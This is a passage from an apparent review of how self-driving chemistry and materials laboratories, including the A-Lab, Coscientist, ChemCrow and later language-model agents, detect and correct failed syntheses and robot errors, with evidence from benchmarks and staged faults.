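| Ba₄InSbO₈ | 50 | 1,000 °C | Heated to 1,100 °C | No target detected |
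| Mg₃NiO₄ | 11 | 1,000 °C | Reground, reheated for 4 hours | Pure target |
| Ca₂Sn₃O₈ | 18 | 1,000 °C | Reground, reheated for 4 hours | No obvious change |
| Ca₃Ti₃Cr₂O₁₂ | 48 | 1,100 °C | Reground, reheated for 4 hours | No obvious change |
| Ca₂Ti₃O₈ | 7 | 1,100 °C | Reground, reheated for 1 day | No obvious change |
| CaTiNiP₂O₉ | 35 | 1,100 °C | Reground, reheated for 1 day | No obvious change |

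Driving force did not predict which repairs would succeed. Both successful targets had low driving forces, while all five targets above 30 meV per atom failed. Low driving force may explain why these reactions were slow as a group, but other factors evidently determine whether more heat or grinding will help.

The A-Lab had the heating and mixing equipment needed for both successful repairs. The yttrium gallium indium oxide needed 1,100 °C, a temperature the A-Lab had already used for the first calcium iron phosphate recipes. The magnesium nickel oxide needed regrinding, and the A-Lab already had the type of mixer that the researchers used. But it had no software that could choose a hotter furnace setting and no way to send heated powder back to the mixer.

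The two repairs would raise the success rate from 63% to 67%. Szymanski and colleagues say it would rise further, to 70%, if better calculations also excluded the three doubtful compounds from the target list. Both figures are estimates of what a modified A-Lab might achieve, not results of the autonomous campaign.

One of the failed repairs also gives limited support to ARROWS3's prediction that the intermediates of CaTiNiP₂O₉ would not react further. The algorithm had abandoned the target on that basis, and another day of heating at 1,100 °C did not make them react.

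### Every correction depended on the X-ray analysis

The A-Lab used its own XRD analysis to determine whether a recipe had failed, which intermediates had formed and when to stop. If the analysis wrongly identified the target in a sample, the lab could end the search too early. A mistake in the analysis could also add a false reaction to the shared database and lead the lab to avoid good ingredients for other targets.

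The program that performed the Rietveld refinements was trained on only eight patterns, all of the same lithium manganese oxide. Its developers tested it on three mixtures of two known compounds, and it recovered the proportions fairly accurately. Many of the A-Lab's samples were harder to analyse because they contained three or more compounds and the target's pattern was simulated.

Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that the automated analysis may not identify every compound in a mixture. They consider it generally reliable for the most abundant one, whose identity guides the search. However, ARROWS3 also needs to recognise the intermediates, which may be present in small amounts. According to the supplement, the algorithm keeps working when the analysis is incomplete but learns less from each experiment.

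After the campaign, the researchers refined the X-ray patterns by hand and checked whether known compounds could explain them without the target. All six targets recovered by active learning passed this check. But the check used the same X-ray data and came too late to correct any of the A-Lab's decisions.

### Later campaigns

The A-Lab's group has since given its software more options and collected much more data on reactions. Its later papers do not report how many initially failed targets the software recovered, so 6 of 23 appears to be the only such figure for the A-Lab.

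In a campaign on possible battery materials, people again made most of the corrections after failed syntheses. In *Synthetic accessibility and sodium ion conductivity*, Walters, Fei and colleagues (2025) used the A-Lab to try to make a family of sodium phosphates that had been calculated to be stable or nearly stable. Most attempts failed, often because an intermediate sodium phosphate would not react with the remaining metal oxide. The campaign produced one new member of the family, Na₄SnP₂O₉, in a powder that contained more than 30% impurities by weight.

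The researchers then varied the starting powders, the heating and the mixing. The target compound did not form below 750 °C, made up about 85% of the powder between 900 and 1,000 °C, and disappeared at 1,100 °C. A preliminary low-temperature hold at 80 to 150 °C gave more than 85% target compound, while a hold at 200 to 275 °C gave less than 70%. For one of the mixing methods, the researchers had to grind the powders by hand because many phosphates are sticky.

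They found little relation between a recipe's total reaction energy and its yield. This is a reason to be cautious about ranking recipes by calculated energies, especially before anyone knows which intermediates will form. It does not directly contradict ARROWS3, which considers the energy left after the intermediates have formed.

*The Precursor Genome* reports an A-Lab campaign that heated 1,035 pairs of powders for an hour each, far more than the 88 pairwise reactions recorded in 2023. The temperatures followed Tammann's rule, a rule of thumb that reactions begin at about two-thirds of the pair's lower melting point. Human experts checked every automated X-ray refinement and redid those they judged wrong.

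Walters, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis*, found that only 25% of the powder pairs formed a compound containing elements from both. Temperature was a better guide than reaction energy to whether a pair would react, with 11% reacting at 200 to 300 °C and 70% at 800 to 900 °C. They then trained a model to predict the temperature at which a reaction starts. On 26 reactions with measured starting temperatures, its average error was 88 °C, compared with 131 °C for Tammann's rule. The model's error is still almost as large as one of ARROWS3's 100 °C steps. The model could help a laboratory choose better temperatures, but the researchers did not test whether it rescues failed syntheses.

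Unlike ARROWS3, the glovebox version of the A-Lab can change a sample's composition as well as its heating temperature. In its campaign on lithium chlorides for batteries, Fei and colleagues used agents based on the language model GPT-5 to design 263 of the 352 samples. One agent searched for unexpected results, proposed an explanation and adjusted the synthesis. It detected signs of unreacted powder in a lithium manganese scandium chloride heated at 450 °C and raised the temperature to 500 °C and then 550 °C. The reaction became more complete and the conductivity roughly tripled. The final sample also had a slightly different composition, so the higher temperature may not account for the whole improvement.

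The agents had less success with another promising material, which contained 15 to 30% of an unwanted lithium chloride compound. They ordered several follow-up experiments but never removed the impurity without losing the high conductivity.

Over the campaign, the number of samples with both good conductivity and high purity rose from one of the agents' first 75 (1.33%) to four of their last 75 (5.33%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. These figures measure progress towards a material with useful properties, so they cannot be compared with the A-Lab's 6 of 23.

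A laboratory in Tokyo has shown how an agent can recover from a wrong explanation of a failure. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to grow well-ordered films of lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery material. Its first film, grown at 600 °C, failed, and the agent concluded that the temperature was too high. The agent had to alternate between conditions it predicted would work and conditions it predicted would fail, so it next tried 700 °C, predicting a poor film, and got a good one. After 18 experiments it had found the best range, 650 to 690 °C. This was an easier problem than the A-Lab's, because the material was well known and the agent had only one variable to adjust.

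Feedback does not help if the necessary method is unavailable. In *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026), a chemist and a language model each planned syntheses of the samarium cobalt oxide Sm₂CoO₄ and revised their plans after seeing the X-ray results. Both plans failed before and after revision. In the only published synthesis, the compound was grown from a laser-heated melt under argon, while both plans relied on heating mixed powders.

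## Demonstrations by Coscientist, ChemCrow and later language-model agents

When a synthesis failed, the A-Lab's original software could only follow rules its developers had written in advance. A language-model agent plans its own steps, so in principle it could handle failures its developers never anticipated. Most of the evidence on whether agents do this comes from demonstrations.

Coscientist and ChemCrow were among the first language-model agents to run chemistry experiments on laboratory equipment. Both used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Current models are far more capable, so the mistakes these two systems made are mainly of historical interest. The design of the demonstrations still matters, because anyone presenting a newer agent also has to show whether it corrected errors in the chemistry or only in the code.

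### Coscientist's planner and its four commands

A copy of GPT-4 called the Planner runs Coscientist. It receives a request in plain English, such as one to perform several Suzuki reactions, and works through it by issuing four commands:

- GOOGLE passes a question to a second language model, which searches the web and summarises what it finds.
- PYTHON runs calculations in an isolated container, so that faulty code cannot harm the user's computer.
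- DOCUMENTATION looks up the manuals for the laboratory equipment.
- EXPERIMENT sends code to the equipment or gives a person a procedure to follow.

The Planner receives the output of each command before choosing the next one. If the code fails, the Planner receives that result and can rewrite the code.

The manuals were important because GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, before the release of a combined heater and shaker that Coscientist needed. According to *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023), the preprint of the Coscientist paper, a program searches the robot's manual by converting each of its 14 sections into a list of numbers that represents the section's meaning. It converts the Planner's question the same way and returns the sections whose numbers are closest.

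### Coscientist's documented errors

The best-known error is an incorrect heater-shaker command, which Coscientist wrote while preparing two palladium-catalysed reactions and corrected using the manual. *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner*, an article by Stoughton for the US National Science Foundation, reports that no human prompted the correction. The article opens by saying that the system succeeded on its first try, but this is true only of the chemical procedure, since the code had to be corrected.

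Boiko and colleagues describe a less familiar example in which Coscientist fixed its code twice. During a calculation about how the Suzuki reaction works, it tried to use SymPy, a mathematics package that the container did not have. After receiving the error message, it rewrote the calculation in basic Python. The new code ran but displayed nothing, because GPT-4 had written it as if Python would show the result automatically, so Coscientist added a print command.

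Coscientist wrote valid code for a chromatography run on a caffeine standard at the remotely operated Emerald Cloud Lab, where the laboratory's own software selected the column, solvents and other settings. The code ran successfully, but air entered the instrument with the sample. Boiko and colleagues point out the air bubble in the results and cite it as a reason to develop automated quality control for cloud laboratories. They do not describe Coscientist detecting the bubble or repeating the run, so this appears to have been a silent error that people found afterwards.

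Coscientist also needed human help with the simple task of working out which of three wells in a plate held red liquid, which held yellow and which held blue. It diluted a little of each liquid, requested measurements of how strongly the samples absorbed light at different wavelengths, and wrote code to find the wavelength each absorbed most strongly. These wavelengths were 530, 430 and 630 nanometres. A liquid's colour is complementary to the colour it absorbs, so one that absorbs green light looks red. Coscientist matched the wavelengths to the liquids' colours correctly, but only after the user told it to think about how different colours absorb light.

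In the transcript, the user gives this hint in the same message that announces the data, before Coscientist had tried to interpret anything, so the transcript doesn't show what Coscientist would have got wrong without it. The preprint describes the puzzle as correctly solved in its main text and mentions the hint only in an appendix. The published article says the hint was necessary.

Some of Coscientist's mistakes were chemical and produced no error message. The preprint includes a plan for making the sweetener aspartame in which the product lacks a methyl group. For the published article, the group also graded written synthesis plans from several language models. Some models without web access proposed making nitroaniline by direct nitration, which gives a mixture with very little of the desired compound. GPT-4 with web search got the highest possible score on nitroaniline in every trial.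 People judged whether the chemistry was right, and the group did not test these plans in the laboratory.

### What the cross-coupling result shows

Coscientist's main physical demonstration was a pair of cross-coupling reactions, in which a palladium catalyst joins two carbon-based molecules. The Suzuki reaction was meant to join phenylboronic acid to a benzene ring carrying a halogen atom, giving biphenyl. The Sonogashira reaction was meant to join phenylacetylene to a similar ring, giving diphenylacetylene.

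People prepared a plate of stock solutions containing both starting materials, several halogen compounds, two catalysts, two bases and a solvent. Coscientist looked up the reactions, chose the ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote the code for a liquid-handling robot. Chemistry World reported that it designed the procedure in less than four minutes.

Boiko and colleagues analysed the products by gas chromatography followed by mass spectrometry, which measures the masses of molecules and their fragments. The Suzuki mixture contained a component whose mass and main fragment matched biphenyl. The Sonogashira mixture contained one with the expected mass and a fragment pattern very close to that of a pure reference sample. This is good evidence that both compounds were present.

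It does not show how well the reactions worked. The article gives no yields, and the preprint's appendix on the experimental results contains only the two chromatograms. Mass spectrometry can detect a product that makes up only a small part of a mixture, so the yields could have been high or quite low.

The article also describes no control reactions, so it is unclear how much of the biphenyl came from the Suzuki reaction. Two molecules of phenylboronic acid can also couple with each other to give biphenyl, a common side reaction. A run without the halogen compound would have shown how much biphenyl formed this way. The intended reaction is still the likelier explanation, since the ingredients were standard. The Sonogashira result does not have this problem, because two molecules of phenylacetylene would combine into a compound heavier than the intended product.

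The task was also fairly forgiving, because Coscientist could make the target, biphenyl, by reacting phenylboronic acid with either bromobenzene or iodobenzene. When the group had it plan the experiment repeatedly, its choices varied, but it never made the basic mistake of selecting phenylboronic acid for the Sonogashira reaction. These repeated plans are better evidence of reliability than a single success, but the article reports measured products for only one Suzuki mixture and one Sonogashira mixture.

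People did more of the work than the phrase "autonomous chemical research" might suggest. They moved the plates by hand, although the group states that humans made no decisions. Gabe Gomes, who led the project, told Chemistry World that Coscientist runs experiments and analyses the results. It analysed the colour measurements, but Stoughton reports that Daniil Boiko, one of the doctoral students, analysed the cross-coupling samples. Neither the article nor the preprint describes anyone giving those results back to Coscientist and asking it to improve the reaction, so the cross-coupling demonstration was not a closed loop.

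### Learning from yields in a database

The group tested whether GPT-4 could learn from experimental results, using two published datasets rather than new experiments. The model chose reaction conditions, received the yield from the dataset, and chose again, up to 20 times. Twenty choices covered 5.2% of the possible combinations in one dataset and 6.9% in the other.

Boiko and colleagues scored each choice by its normalised advantage:

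normalised advantage = (yield of this choice − average yield) / (best possible yield − average yield)

A score of 1 means the model found the best conditions, and 0 means it did no better than a random choice would on average. If the average yield were 40% and the best 90%, a choice yielding 65% would score 0.5.

GPT-4's scores rose over the 20 rounds. Giving it ten known yields at the start improved its first guesses, but it ended at about the same level. It also outscored Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing experiments, though the group cautions that the two approaches may balance exploring and exploiting differently. GPT-4 may have seen the datasets during training, but the group thinks its first guesses would have been better if it had.

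This test is the closest the Coscientist paper comes to correcting a disappointing reaction. GPT-4 could respond to a low yield by trying something else. It had to give a chemical reason for each choice, but the score did not depend on whether those reasons were correct. Every yield in the dataset was already a usable number, so GPT-4 never had to consider whether a pipette had missed a well or an air bubble had spoiled the measurement.

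### Criticism of Coscientist

No one seems to have published a formal critique of Coscientist like the one Leeman and colleagues wrote about the A-Lab. The most specific reservations came from Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a chemist at the University of Toronto, in Chemistry World. He called the paper a good first step but wanted evidence that the system was very robust, and noted that Coscientist had not yet led to any published discoveries.

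In the same article, Gomes said that Coscientist had since run more than 1,000 reactions in a weekend, compared with the handful in the paper. This suggests that the system did not break down often, but he did not say how many of the reactions failed or how often people stepped in.

Outside researchers also have limited means of checking the original work, because the group withheld its full code, data and prompts over safety concerns and released a simpler version that may not give the same results. The paper's reviewers could use the system through a web application. *CMU-Designed Artificially Intelligent Coscientist Automates Scientific Discovery*, a university press release by Duffy, calls the work fully traceable and reproducible because the system documents each step, but readers without access to the full system cannot test that claim directly.

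### How ChemCrow repaired rejected procedures

To make a compound on RoboRXN, IBM's synthesis platform, ChemCrow calls a tool that requests a synthesis plan and converts it into a list of machine actions.

RoboRXN checks this list before running it and often finds problems, such as too little solvent or an invalid purification step. A person would normally fix these. In ChemCrow, a language model reads the errors and warnings, changes the procedure and submits it again until the platform accepts it. Bran and colleagues present this as evidence that ChemCrow can adapt a procedure without human help. They don't report how many rounds of changes each synthesis needed or how often the repair failed.

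The platform's approval means only that the machine can carry out the steps; the reaction may still fail. A change made to gain approval may also affect the chemistry. For example, adding solvent dilutes the reactants, which usually slows the reaction.

Once RoboRXN accepts the procedure, the tool asks the user for permission to start. It returns a success message as soon as the synthesis is launched, so ChemCrow can receive it hours before anyone knows whether the flask contains the right compound.

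### Four syntheses and a dye

The insect repellent that ChemCrow made on RoboRXN was DEET, and the three catalysts are named after the chemists Schreiner, Ricci and Takemoto. Each reaction took place in a single step in a steel reactor. The platform's products went through liquid chromatography and mass spectrometry, with these results:

| Product | Reaction conditions | Expected mass | Measured mass |
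|---|---|---|---|
| DEET | 1 hour at 25 °C | 192 | 192.14 |
| Schreiner's catalyst | 1 hour at 60 °C | 501 | 501.02 |
| Ricci's catalyst | 24 hours at room temperature | 421 | 421.08 |
| Takemoto's catalyst | 24 hours at 25 °C | 413 | 413.14 |

The masses support the claim that the four compounds formed. As with Coscientist, no yields are reported. The experimental procedures in the preprint by Bran and colleagues describe no purification except a simple extraction for DEET, and no analysis except the mass measurement.

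A mass measurement also cannot distinguish between molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. Takemoto's catalyst is meant to favour one of two mirror-image products, so the catalyst itself must have the right handedness. The procedure describes the starting diamine only as "trans", a term that covers both mirror-image forms.

The published procedures also appear to contain errors. The table is supposed to list masses for molecules that have gained a hydrogen ion, but the value it gives for Takemoto's catalyst, 413.14, is the mass without that ion. It should be about 414. In the procedures for Schreiner's and Takemoto's catalysts, the amounts of dissolved ingredients are ten times too large for the stated volumes and concentrations. These are probably errors in writing up the work, and they don't show that the syntheses failed, but they would make it hard to calculate a yield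 from the published description.

Bran and colleagues acknowledge that a person using the same tools one at a time could probably have got the same results. ChemCrow's contribution was to choose the tools, connect them and deal with the problems the platform reported.

ChemCrow also helped to find a new dye. Following a user's instructions, it cleaned a dataset, trained a machine-learning model to predict the wavelength a molecule absorbs most strongly, and suggested a molecule for a target of 369 nanometres. When chemists made the molecule, it absorbed most strongly at 336 nanometres, 33 below the target. Bran and colleagues describe the molecule as having approximately the desired property.

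Chemists appear to have made the dye by hand, since the procedure describes two reactions in round-bottom flasks, each followed by purification on a silica column. The analysis was more thorough than for the robot's products because it included nuclear magnetic resonance, which gives information about how a molecule's atoms are connected. The paper does not describe ChemCrow receiving the measured wavelength, explaining the 33-nanometre difference or proposing a better molecule.

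### Why the human and GPT-4 graders disagreed

Bran and colleagues also compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 without tools. Four expert chemists graded the answers to a set of tasks, most of which involved planning a synthesis, designing a molecule or explaining a reaction. To reduce bias, the researchers shuffled the order of the answers and rewrote ChemCrow's in a style more like GPT-4's. A separate copy of GPT-4 also graded the answers.

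The chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* gives their average accuracy scores as 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4. The GPT-4 grader rated GPT-4 higher.

For Takemoto's catalyst, ChemCrow proposed a single reaction with suitable conditions, while GPT-4 without tools proposed a long route with unnecessary steps that did not lead to the target. The GPT-4 grader still gave the long route the higher mark and described it as showing "deep understanding of organic synthesis". Bran and colleagues conclude that the grader favored fluent, complete-looking answers because it lacked the knowledge to spot their errors.

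The chemists preferred GPT-4 without tools on easy tasks such as making DEET or paracetamol, which it could probably answer from memory, and they rated the two systems' quality of reasoning about equally. The group chose the tasks itself, in consultation with chemists, and acknowledges that this may have introduced bias.

The disagreement suggests that a self-driving laboratory should not let a language model judge its own success without reliable measurements. A model that cannot identify why a plan is wrong may also accept a plausible but mistaken explanation of a failed experiment.

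### Repairing code and diagnosing a reaction

Most repairs by Coscientist and ChemCrow began when a program rejected an instruction. The error message alerted the agent to the problem and often showed roughly where it was. The agent could try a correction within seconds, using almost no resources, and the same program would then accept or reject it.

A reaction that doesn't give the expected product is much harder to diagnose, because different faults can produce the same chromatogram. If Coscientist's Suzuki mixture had shown no detectable biphenyl, the cause could have been an inactive catalyst, a well the robot missed, a heater that didn't reach the right temperature, or biphenyl that formed but never entered the instrument.

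To diagnose the problem, an agent would have to think of possible causes and choose an experiment whose result would depend on which one was true. For instance, it might run a known reaction with the same catalyst, or inject a pure sample of biphenyl. Each test takes time and material, and could itself go wrong. Changing the conditions until the yield improves may rescue the reaction, but it doesn't necessarily identify the cause.

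The lack of an error message is only part of the difficulty. Coscientist's second SymPy repair also started without one, because the code ran but displayed nothing. GPT-4 could still identify the problem because a calculation should produce a visible answer, and there are few reasons why working code would not. In chemistry, the right result is often unknown in advance, and there are more possible causes of a failure.

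An agent can also misinterpret a correct result. Bran and colleagues asked ChemCrow five times to predict how a molecule with a triple bond would react over two different palladium catalysts. Its prediction tool returned the correct products every time. But in two of the runs, GPT-4 misread the second product as a compound that still had a double bond, and then gave a wrong explanation of how the reactions differed. No program raised an error, because the mistake was in GPT-4's interpretation.

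### Agents of 2025 and 2026

Later agents have run many more experiments and received the results themselves. In 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated cloud laboratory to improve cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a test-tube mixture instead of living cells. The model designed the experiments, interpreted the data and proposed new hypotheses over repeated rounds. According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the cost per gram of protein fell by 40% compared with the previous best method, and the amount of protein per litre rose by 27%.

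Software checked that GPT-5's designs were properly specified before they reached the laboratory, but people still had to deal with at least one impossible design. When the team gave the model access to new ingredients, it included so many that it set the amount of water to a negative number. Ginkgo's technicians noticed the problem and ran the experiments anyway, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. They must have changed the recipe to do so. A simple software rule could have caught this error, so either the automatic checks did not include one or the team added it later.

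The cost reduction is stronger evidence of learning from physical results than anything in the Coscientist or ChemCrow papers. It is weaker evidence of diagnosis, because a model can find cheaper mixtures by using correlations between ingredients and results, without identifying why a particular mixture failed.

A project by OpenAI and the chemistry company Molecule.one came closer to diagnosis. It connected GPT-5.4 to Maria, Molecule.one's system of chemistry software and an automated laboratory, and asked the model to improve an important type of reaction. The model chose the Chan–Lam coupling of primary sulfonamides, which is useful for making drugs but often gives poor yields. It proposed that TEMPO and similar mild oxidants would raise the yield and help with side products.

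Over two rounds of experiments, the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, according to AI Brief's *OpenAI says GPT-5.4 helped improve a medicinal chemistry reaction* (2026). Yields improved for 88% of the boronic acids tested and 83% of the sulfonamides. Chemists then checked the finding by hand, and TEMPO again gave better results than the same reaction without an oxidant. Coscientist's Suzuki result lacked this kind of control.

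GPT-5.4 also reanalysed the data from the first round and proposed the second. *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, sjastrzebski's account from Molecule.one's side of the project, describes the system as largely autonomous. Piotr Byrski, the company's chief executive, told R&D World that people wrote the prompts, gave the final approval for experiments, made minor corrections to the procedures, carried out the final validation and wrote the paper.

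In this project, the model identified a plausible reason for a reaction's poor performance and proposed a remedy that worked. But chemists already knew that the reaction was difficult, and the model formed its hypothesis before running the experiments, so it was not explaining an unexpected failure in its own laboratory. The higher yields are also stronger evidence that TEMPO helps than for any particular explanation of how it helps. A stricter test would be to ask the model why yields did not improve for some of the boronic acids and sulfonamides, then check its explanation with new experiments.

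The agents in the A-Lab's glovebox laboratory and in Tokyo each responded to a disappointing sample of their own by proposing an explanation and then trying a different temperature. Both are simple examples of chemical diagnosis from a measured result. Temperature was an obvious possible cause in each case, and neither agent had to work out whether the fault lay in the chemistry, the robot or the instrument.

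These examples are still unusual. The February 2026 review *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models* finds that most studies of language models in catalysis are proofs of concept that rely on narrow tasks, carefully selected tools and substantial human oversight.

The Liverpool group behind the mobile robot chemist compared language models directly with human chemists in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*. Yeow, Xiao and colleagues also had the models repeat their decisions for the first and 24th batches of experiments 20 times each, to measure how much the choices varied by chance. Most published demonstrations do not include a test of this kind.

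## Controlled tests of automatic error detection and correction

Researchers can test error detection by deliberately introducing faults, or by writing out the correct solution to a task beforehand. They then count the errors the system misses and the correct steps it flags by mistake (false alarms).

### AutoLabs and its self-checks

AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a plain-English request into a procedure for the Big Kahuna, a machine that dispenses, heats and stirs chemicals in racks of vials. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025) measured how much a self-checking step improved these procedures.

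A supervisor agent talks to the user and passes the work to five others. They clarify the request, calculate the amounts of each chemical, assign chemicals to vials, add steps such as heating, and write the final list of steps, which another agent then checks. Conventional code does most of the translation into the robot's file format, because the group found it more reliable than a language model for this job.

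The checking agent has two modes. In guided mode, it works through a fixed series of checks for common language-model mistakes, such as using the wrong units or leaving too little time for heating. In unguided mode, it receives the whole conversation along with the steps and looks for mistakes of any kind. It rewrites the procedure until it finds nothing else to correct, up to a maximum of five times.

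The five benchmark tasks ranged from easy to hard:

- preparing eight calibration samples of naphthalene in methanol
- mixing battery electrolytes from three salts
- running a set of reactions at three concentrations of ammonia
- making esters from acids and alcohols, then diluting samples and moving them to a second plate
- making esters again, but stopping the reaction at six different times

The group wrote a correct procedure for each task and ran 20 versions of AutoLabs ten times each. The versions differed in the number of agents, the language models, the calculation tools and the type of self-check. Whenever AutoLabs asked a question, a script told it to use its best judgement.

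One score, F1, measures whether the procedure has the right steps. It combines precision, the share of generated steps that belong in the procedure, with recall, the share of required steps that appear:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The other score, the normalised root-mean-square error (nRMSE), measures errors in the amounts of chemicals in the vials:

nRMSE = √(average of (generated amount − correct amount)²) / (largest correct amount − smallest correct amount)

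Guided checks mainly improved the steps, while unguided checks mainly improved the amounts. Compared with the basic version, unguided checks reduced nRMSE by 37% for a single agent without a reasoning model and by more than 50% for every other type of system. However, the unguided checker always used o3-mini, a reasoning model, even when the other agents used the weaker GPT-4o, so some of the improvement may have come from the better model rather than from checking the work a second time.

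The choice of model alone made a large difference. Using o3-mini throughout reduced nRMSE by 75% for single-agent systems and 83% for multi-agent ones. GPT-4o often treated a 1% solution of ethylene carbonate as the pure chemical, so the vials would have contained far too little of it, and a robot would have followed the procedure without raising an exception. Both models are now well behind the best available, so a newer system would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

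The best version had an average nRMSE of about 0.03, but a procedure with a serious error can have an nRMSE that low. In the timed ester task, each two-millilitre sample needs 0.1 millilitres of dilute sulfuric acid as a catalyst and up to about 1.5 millilitres of water. A procedure that omitted the acid from every vial but was otherwise correct would also have an nRMSE of roughly 0.03. The omission would affect F1, but only as a missing step.

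The group also tested AutoLabs with human help. An engineer who knew the Big Kahuna well improved most of the results, but missed some errors, including omitted stirring commands and caps assigned to the wrong plate. With help from people without chemistry expertise, AutoLabs did worse on the easier tasks than it did on its own, perhaps because their answers to its questions were unclear.

All these scores measure how closely written procedures match written answers. Panapitiya and colleagues do not report running the procedures on the Big Kahuna, so their results show how well AutoLabs corrects a plan but not whether the corrected plan works.

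### Planted errors in robot code

*AEGIS* describes an Argonne system that checks programs for the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost pipetting robot, before they run. A language model compares each program with 22 written rules. One rule requires a fresh pipette tip between a DNA sample and the control that should contain no DNA. The robot's software would accept a program that reused the tip, even though the contamination could ruin the experiment.

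The Argonne group planted one error in each of 13 programs and tested the checker on these and 11 supposedly correct ones. With the rules, all five language models caught all 13 errors. They also flagged two of the supposedly correct programs. Both were manufacturer's tutorials, and both did contain a tip-reuse error.

With the rules, the models wrongly flagged one to three of the nine correct programs. Without them, four of the five models wrongly flagged six to eight. GPT-4o still caught every planted error without the rules, but it also flagged eight of the nine correct programs, so its perfect detection rate is little evidence that it could tell faulty programs from correct ones.

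### Misplaced racks

LIRA, a camera system from the University of Liverpool, checks whether a mobile robot has put racks and sample plates in the right place. Zhou, Veeramani and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories*.

The robot photographs a printed marker at each station to correct its estimate of its position. This takes about five seconds, compared with 53 seconds for the laboratory's earlier method, in which the robot touched a metal cube.

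The robot photographs an object after putting it down. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, then answers a question such as whether the white rack is properly in its holder. If the answer is no, the model names the direction in which the rack is out of place and assesses whether the robot can correct it. The robot gives a shifted rack a small push, takes another photograph and repeats the process until the rack passes the check. If the rack has rotated, the system pauses the run and requests human help.

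The group trained the model on 540 photographs of racks and plates that people had placed correctly, shifted in one of four directions or rotated. Before this training, the model judged 77.7% of placements correctly and identified the direction of the error 25.5% of the time. Training raised these figures to 97.9% and 96.8%.

LIRA's 97.5% score comes from 200 cases in which people moved racks and plates by hand. The model made five mistakes, but Zhou and colleagues do not say how many were missed errors and how many were false alarms. One run of the workflow includes 11 inspections, so if the model wrongly flagged 2.5% of correct placements, about a quarter of runs would include at least one false alarm, and the robot might push a rack that was already in the right place.

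The evidence for correction is weaker than the evidence for detection. The robot made no placement errors when it ran the workflow normally, so LIRA had no naturally occurring errors to correct. Zhou and colleagues demonstrate the corrective push but do not report its success rate.

### Misplaced glass slides

Transparent objects are harder for a camera to see. *Closed-Loop Robotic Manipulation of Transparent Substrates for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Fontenot, Gorti and colleagues, 2025) describes ASHE, a system that loads flat glass slides into a self-driving laboratory at MIT. A slightly crooked slide can spoil both the coating and the later measurements.

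ASHE shines blue light into the side of the slide in the dark, which makes the edges glow. One program finds the edges and checks whether the slide overlaps its slot by at least 90%. A neural network, trained on 996 images of misplaced slides and 994 of correctly placed ones, checks for smaller errors. If the slide fails either check, the robot throws it away and loads a new one.

The group first tested detection on 36 staged errors:

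| Size of error | Number staged | Caught by the edge check | Caught by the neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Medium | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Small | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The edge check therefore added nothing in this test. It could still be useful if the neural network failed on an unusual image, but none of the 36 cases showed this.

Fontenot and colleagues then programmed the robot to misplace ten slides. ASHE detected all ten errors, and the second attempt succeeded every time. In a further 130 loadings with no programmed errors, the robot misplaced two slides. ASHE detected and replaced both, and a human expert who checked every placement found no missed errors or false alarms.

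This is strong evidence that the machine can complete a correction without help, even when nobody staged the fault. However, two natural faults are too few for a precise detection rate, and the successful repairs required little diagnosis, since ASHE can replace a crooked slide without identifying the cause. The system also works with only one size of slide. To use another size, the group would have to redesign the dispenser and gripper and retrain the neural network.

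False alarms matter when faults are rare. Over the 130 loadings, a detector that wrongly flagged 2.5% of correct placements would have raised about three false alarms, more than there were real errors. A false alarm in ASHE wastes one clean slide and a little time. It would waste much more if the system threw away a finished sample.

### Missing vials and suggestions from CRESt

*Speak, Start, See, Sense* tested whether a small set of photographs is enough to train a camera system to recognise badly placed vials. The project started with fewer than 50 images of 20-millilitre vials in racks and added altered copies to bring the total to 205. The images showed one acceptable arrangement and three with missing or misplaced objects.

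The best image-recognition model reached a precision of 96%, meaning that 96% of the objects it reported were correct. This figure does not count the objects the model missed, so it is not a detection rate for faults. Altered copies of training images help a model handle different lighting or camera angles, but they do not add new kinds of mistake. When the system finds an error, it alerts a person and suggests a correction, but it does not move the vial itself.

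CRESt, another MIT system, described in Nature in 2025, also leaves most corrections to people. It uses robots, cameras and language models to search for new materials. According to MIT News' *AI system learns from many types of scientific information and runs experiments*, it explored more than 900 chemical compositions over three months and found an eight-element fuel-cell catalyst.

Early in the project, repeated experiments gave inconsistent results. The group connected cameras to vision-language models, which could detect a millimetre-sized deviation in a sample's shape or a pipette that had moved something out of place. The models suggested causes and solutions by text and voice. The researchers adopted some of the suggestions and their results became more consistent, but they still did most of the debugging themselves.

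MIT News does not report how many problems the cameras caught or missed. The improvement suggests some of the advice was useful, but it does not show how often the diagnoses were right, because the researchers chose which suggestions to follow.

### Pipetting faults on a working robot

The strongest physical test from 2026 appears to be the second half of the Argonne study, in which researchers planted faults during live runs and reported many that went undetected. The OT-2 has no sensor to check whether it has drawn up or released the right amount of liquid, so a partly filled well goes unnoticed unless the laboratory adds a way to detect it.

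The Argonne group put an ordinary webcam in front of the robot. For each well, the software takes four images of the pipette tip: before it draws up liquid, while it moves, as it releases the liquid and afterwards. A statistical model trained only on normal pipetting then reconstructs the images. It reconstructs unusual images poorly, so a large error is a warning sign. By default, the software sends only images of the unusual wells to a vision-language model, Claude Opus 4.7, which decides whether to pause the robot.

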